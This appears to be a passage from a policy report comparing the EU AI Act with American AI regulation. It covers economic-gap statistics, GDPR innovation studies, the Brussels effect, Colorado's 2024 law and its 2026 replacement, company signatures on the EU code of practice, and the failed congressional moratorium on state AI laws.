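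World Bank figures support Cruz's numbers at market exchange rates. In 1993 the United States produced about $6.9 trillion and the EU's twelve members at the time about $7 trillion. Guthrie's numbers do not match the World Bank's for the EU. In 2008 the combined economy of today's 27 members was 10% larger than America's, or 30% larger with Britain included. His numbers are closer to those for the euro area, the smaller group of countries that use the euro.

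The current gap depends heavily on the method used to measure it. The table uses rounded World Bank figures for 2024, except for the purchasing-power row, which uses International Monetary Fund estimates. The American economy was about $29.2 trillion in each case.

| How the European economy is measured | Size in 2024 | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| 27 EU members, market exchange rate | $19.4 trillion | about 50% |
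| The same, with Britain added back | $23.0 trillion | 27% |
| 27 members, at 2008's exchange rate | $26.4 trillion | 11% |
| 27 members, adjusted for purchasing power | $28.0 trillion | 4% |
| Euro area only, market exchange rate | $16.4 trillion | 78% |

The euro was worth about $1.47 in 2008 and $1.08 in 2024, so Europe's output shrank in dollars even where it had grown in euros. Purchasing-power figures adjust for this and other price differences, since a dollar buys more in much of Europe than in the United States. Britain's exit removed about $3.6 trillion from the EU's total but didn't immediately make anyone poorer. The comparison also depends on population, which since 1993 has grown by about 30% in the United States and 7% in today's EU.

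Europe has still fallen behind. The American lead over the EU in inflation-adjusted GDP grew from about 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023, according to *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi also found that, excluding the technology sector, European productivity grew about as fast as American productivity over twenty years. This supports Cruz's view that technology explains much of the gap, but it does not establish that regulation held European technology back.

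### Regulation and the other explanations

Lori Trahan told the House hearing that choosing between digital regulation and innovation was a "false choice", and Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, used the same words. They were echoing the title of a 2024 article by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, which the committee entered in the record. Bradford argues that Europe lacks large technology companies mainly for four other reasons:

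- Differences in language and national law make it hard for a start-up to expand across the continent.
- Capital markets are smaller and more divided, so growing companies struggle to raise money.
- Harsher bankruptcy laws make it riskier for a founder to fail and try again.
- Europe has done less to attract skilled immigrants.

Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004, long before the GDPR applied in 2018, which supports Bradford's argument about why Europe fell behind. But a law can still make it harder for Europe to catch up.

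Draghi's report supports parts of both sides' arguments. Heather cited it as finding that burdensome regulation was behind Europe's struggle to compete. Cruz cited what he called a Commission report for the claim that only 6% of global funding for AI start-ups goes to EU firms, and he said the report directly blamed regulation. Draghi gives the same figure. He criticises the EU's roughly 100 technology laws and names the AI Act's extra duties for large models as an example of excessive caution, but he also blames scarce venture capital and a fragmented market, much as Bradford does.

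Studies of the GDPR provide the best evidence that European regulation can reduce innovation. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018) compared venture investment in EU and American technology firms before and after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in the average deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison covers only a few months after the change, so the drop could reflect a temporary pause by investors.

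Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and launches fell by half. Most apps can reach European users, so the researchers had no clearly unaffected group for comparison. Still, both studies count against the idea that regulation does no harm. They are weaker evidence of the size of the AI Act's effect, because the GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties cover a minority of AI systems.

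Bhargava told Trahan he agreed that Europe's many languages and markets had held it back, but said that regulation had too. Some of his firm's European companies had sent auditors material on three models and waited more than a year without a real answer. He did not say which law required those audits.

The AI Act probably did not cause Europe to trail the United States in foundation models, because most of it did not yet apply. Heather told the hearing that Europe had produced three leading foundation models in 2024, compared with 40 in the United States, but the Act's duties for such models began only in August 2025. In May 2025, only the bans and the duty to train staff were in force.

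A law can deter investment and lead companies to spend money preparing for it before it takes effect. In March 2026, Fortune's *Europe can lead in trusted industrialized AI* described firms preparing human resources and banking systems for the Act's high-risk duties while the EU was still deciding whether to delay them.

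## Whether European AI rules spread to the United States

Many of the Act's critics in Congress assumed that European rules would reach the United States even if Congress never copied them. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the May 2025 House hearing that the Act was already influencing state bills. If the critics were right, Congress had to respond to the Act whatever it thought of the law.

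### Why EU rules might spread

Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor whose article Democrats cited at that hearing, named the Brussels effect. She expects an EU rule to spread through companies when five conditions hold. The EU market must be too valuable for foreign firms to abandon, and the EU must have the expertise and powers to enforce the rule. The rule must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a product that complies with it is legal almost everywhere. Customers must have no easy way to avoid the rule by buying elsewhere, and selling separate versions of the product must cost more than selling one.

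The last condition varies greatly between AI products. If a company changes how it trains and tests hiring software for Europe, it would have to maintain two systems to keep the old version for Americans. But a notice telling users they are talking to a chatbot affects only the interface, so a company can show it to Europeans alone.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the draft Act. They estimated that the EU accounted for 5% to 20% of the world's spending on AI. They expected companies to follow some European requirements in other markets, most likely for medical devices, software for hiring and managing workers, and some general-purpose models. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems because firms already tailor them to each country.

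They also thought US legislatures were less likely than China's to copy the Act. They found few American precedents. One was the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which reformers in California, Massachusetts and Maine cited. If the United States did copy the Act, they expected states to go first and the federal government to follow.

Siegmann and Anderljung added that the EU influenced another law only if its action helped cause that law. Resemblance alone does not prove this, because two legislatures may adopt similar rules when they face the same problem. The order of events is a clue, but a law can have influence while it is still a draft.

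### Colorado's law beside the Act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. That was four days before the Council gave the EU Act final approval, but Colorado's legislators could still have borrowed from the European text, which had been public in draft since 2021.

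Witnesses at the May 2025 hearing disagreed about whether European AI rules had spread to the United States. In his written testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) said that Colorado required annual impact assessments "in line with EU requirements". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute replied that calling the Colorado law a continuation of the EU model was "not grounded in fact". She described its disclosures and impact assessments as common sense, and later said that European and state laws had "nothing in common", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce transcript.

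Colorado's AI law and the EU AI Act define an AI system in almost the same words. Colorado's definition, reproduced in Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. But both definitions closely follow one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States, so Colorado need not have taken its wording from the EU.

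Both laws also use the term "high-risk" but apply it differently. The EU lists sensitive uses and regulated products. Colorado's law covered any system that made a "consequential decision" about a consumer or was a substantial factor in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) names eight areas in which a decision could be consequential. The table compares the rules for high-risk systems in the two laws as first adopted.

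| | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Areas in both | Education, employment, credit, essential public services, some health care and insurance | The same, with wider coverage of health care and insurance |
| Areas in only one | Policing, migration, courts, critical infrastructure, biometrics | Housing, legal services |
| Central duty | Provider must meet product requirements and pass a conformity assessment before sale | Developer and deployer must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination |
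| Impact assessment by the deployer | Before first use, mainly by public bodies, lenders and some insurers | Every year, by most deployers |
| Enforcement | National authorities; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | State attorney general, under consumer protection law |

The central duties in the EU and Colorado laws come from different legal traditions. The EU regulates high-risk AI much as it regulates machinery, by setting requirements that a product must meet before sale. Colorado adapted the American law of negligence and discrimination. A developer that made the required disclosures and met the law's other conditions was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. The law also recognised the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, a federal document that also influenced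 the Thune-Klobuchar bill.

Impact assessments were a poor example for Heather to choose. An ordinary private employer using hiring software would have had to complete one every year in Colorado, but the EU Act does not require one from such an employer.

The exemptions are better evidence of borrowing. *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, a February 2025 article by technology policy writer Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares the European text with a similar Virginia bill. The Act exempts four kinds of system from high-risk status, including those that only "perform a narrow procedural task", and Virginia's bill repeated all four in nearly identical language. Colorado's law included two of them. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Kak went too far in saying the laws had nothing in common, though she was right that Colorado had not adopted the European system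 as a whole.

### Colorado's retreat

When Polis signed the law, he warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to simplify it before it took effect. A state task force reported in January 2025 that the interested parties agreed only on minor changes. They could not agree on what made AI a "substantial factor" in a decision or on how much care companies should have to take. By May, Polis was supporting a federal moratorium that would have blocked his state's law.

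Colorado postponed its 2024 law from February to June 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a federal lawsuit then challenged it, and the state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the original will never take effect. CBS News (2026) reported that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time.

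Colorado's new law regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It keeps rules on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also drops impact assessments, the requirement that Heather called European.

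Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to worries about overregulation, and cites the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its own Act as one sign of the same worries. That agreement came too late to explain much of the repeal, since Colorado's governor had been asking for changes for two years. But the EU had been debating a delay for months, which probably made the original Colorado law harder to defend.

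### Other states and the charge of foreign influence

Ball counted ten more states where legislators were considering or preparing rules like Colorado's: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. He called it "a fact" that these measures imported major parts of the EU Act. He also wrote that states were "implementing" such laws, though only Colorado had passed one.

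Neither of the two bills he examined most closely became law in that form. Virginia's governor vetoed the first in March 2025. The Texas bill had borrowed from the EU's list of banned uses as well as its high-risk rules. In June 2025 Texas enacted a much narrower version, which dropped the high-risk duties but kept some bans. Its ban on social scoring by government is one of the clearer examples of European influence on an American statute.

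Ball gave two largely American explanations for the wave of bills. Academics and activists in the United States had worried about biased algorithms since about 2015, and New York City regulated automated hiring tools in 2021, three years before the EU adopted its Act. He thought the immediate cause was a working group of state legislators convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. Nearly every legislator on its steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, often with identical wording. Ball thought the Forum helped export European regulation to state legislatures. The Forum denied coordinating the bills.

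Some critics of the Act went further and accused Europeans of interfering in American policy. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, written testimony for the same hearing, Thierer (2025) said that Europe had ruined its own technology sector and wanted to "hobble" America's. He cited his September 2024 article about "Eurocrats" plotting against American AI on American soil. That November, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that foreign organisations might be trying to influence American AI policy without registering as foreign agents, which federal law requires in some cases.

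European officials lobbied in the United States, and Dragoș Tudorache said openly that he had come to Washington to discuss the Act. But Ball's account of the state bills does not support the idea of a European plot. He wrote that nearly all the big American technology companies funded the working group, though he did not claim that they supported the bills. State legislators can also copy a public European law without foreign prompting.

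### Companies and the code of practice

The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so they cannot yet be used to test Bradford's theory about companies. The chapter on general-purpose models allows an earlier test. Heather feared that its code of practice, though voluntary, would become the benchmark for compliance with the Act and that other countries would copy it.

Most of the leading American developers signed the code. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

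Signing the code does not oblige a company to follow it outside Europe. But a developer usually trains one large model and sells it around the world, so if it tests the model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the Commission, Americans use the same tested model. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted this kind of spread for requirements that affect the early stages of development.

It is harder to show that the EU caused the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for severe risks in 2023, before the Act was final, and Google followed in May 2024. The code may have made these practices more uniform and harder to abandon, but some of the largest signatories had already adopted the basic approach worldwide.

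Companies can also treat Europe separately. In 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama models that could interpret images but withheld them from users in the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly about privacy law. Even so, Bradford's theory works only if companies would rather comply than leave, and Meta chose to keep a product out of a very large market.

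### Canada, Brazil and South Korea

Heather also warned that the Act was spreading to other countries, and named Canada, Brazil and South Korea. But Canada's proposed AI law had already died in January 2025, four months before he testified, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

South Korea has gone furthest, with an AI law that took effect in January 2026 and puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. But the law has no list of banned uses like the EU's, its fines are far smaller, and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

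### The "squeeze" and the ten-year moratorium

In Congress, the possible spread of European rules became an argument against state laws. In a memo for the May 2025 hearing, Republican staff asked how the EU Act served as a "cautionary tale" of overregulation. According to R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, they also asked how far a patchwork of state laws was damaging American competitiveness.

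Adam Thierer of R Street told the hearing that American developers risked being squeezed between the Brussels effect and a "Sacramento effect", his name for excessive regulation by states and cities, after California's capital. He said that more than 1,000 AI bills had appeared in 2025 and that many followed Europe's heavy-handed approach. His written testimony cited Ball's article for this, but Ball had identified only ten states with bills like Colorado's. Kak said that about half of the states' proposals concerned deepfakes.

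Thierer and Heather both supported the proposed ten-year moratorium. Its main provision, quoted in IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House AI task force, told critics to read the exceptions. He said states could still enforce general consumer protection laws, including those against fraud, as long as the laws did not single out AI.

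Obernolte said that nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years and that he hoped Congress would replace it within months. He feared that states would become attached to their own AI laws and resist a national one, as he thought they had done with privacy. The most effective support for his side may have come from Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's 2024 law. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against the law as a state legislator, read several of Polis's criticisms of it at the hearing before identifying their source.

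The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium on 22 May by 215 to 214, with one member voting present, according to MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*. In the Senate, Cruz made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it, saying Congress should pass its own protections before blocking those of the states. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

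### Europe as an argument for a single federal rule

Heather's best argument for the moratorium used Europe as a model. When Lori Trahan called for learning from Europe, he pointed out that the EU would not leave AI rules to each member state. News From The States reported his view that the EU had passed the Act to prevent the kind of patchwork now developing in America.

He was right that the EU wanted common rules to make it easier for a company to sell the same AI system in all its member states. But the EU limited national governments by passing detailed rules of its own, while the moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating federal rules to replace them. Europe's example supports preemption as part of a federal AI law but gives little support to preemption alone.

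Democrats at the hearing made the same distinction without mentioning Europe. Trahan accepted that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, said that Republicans were acting "in the wrong order" and should pass national protections before dealing with preemption. The bipartisan task force that Obernolte led had recommended studying preemption and defining its scope precisely.

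Republicans kept trying to preempt state AI laws after the Senate vote, and they increasingly cited California instead of Europe as the warning. In September 2025 the House Judiciary Committee (2025) held a subcommittee hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, complained that his state was "trying to rival the EU on regulation", according to *Choosing America Over California in AI*, an article by Digital Liberty, a group that opposes such regulation. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

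President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order specifically criticised Colorado's law. WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes* predicts that the courts will decide whether a president can override state law this way. An executive order also does not create the national standard both parties say they want.

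As Siegmann and Anderljung predicted, states were the first to copy parts of the EU Act. Their prediction about what would follow has so far been wrong, because Congress responded by trying to stop the states. The state rules that have since influenced federal drafting are mostly of a different kind from those copied from the EU Act. The 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act drew on frontier-developer laws in California and New York, so of the two effects Thierer describes, the Sacramento effect has more visibly influenced a federal bill.
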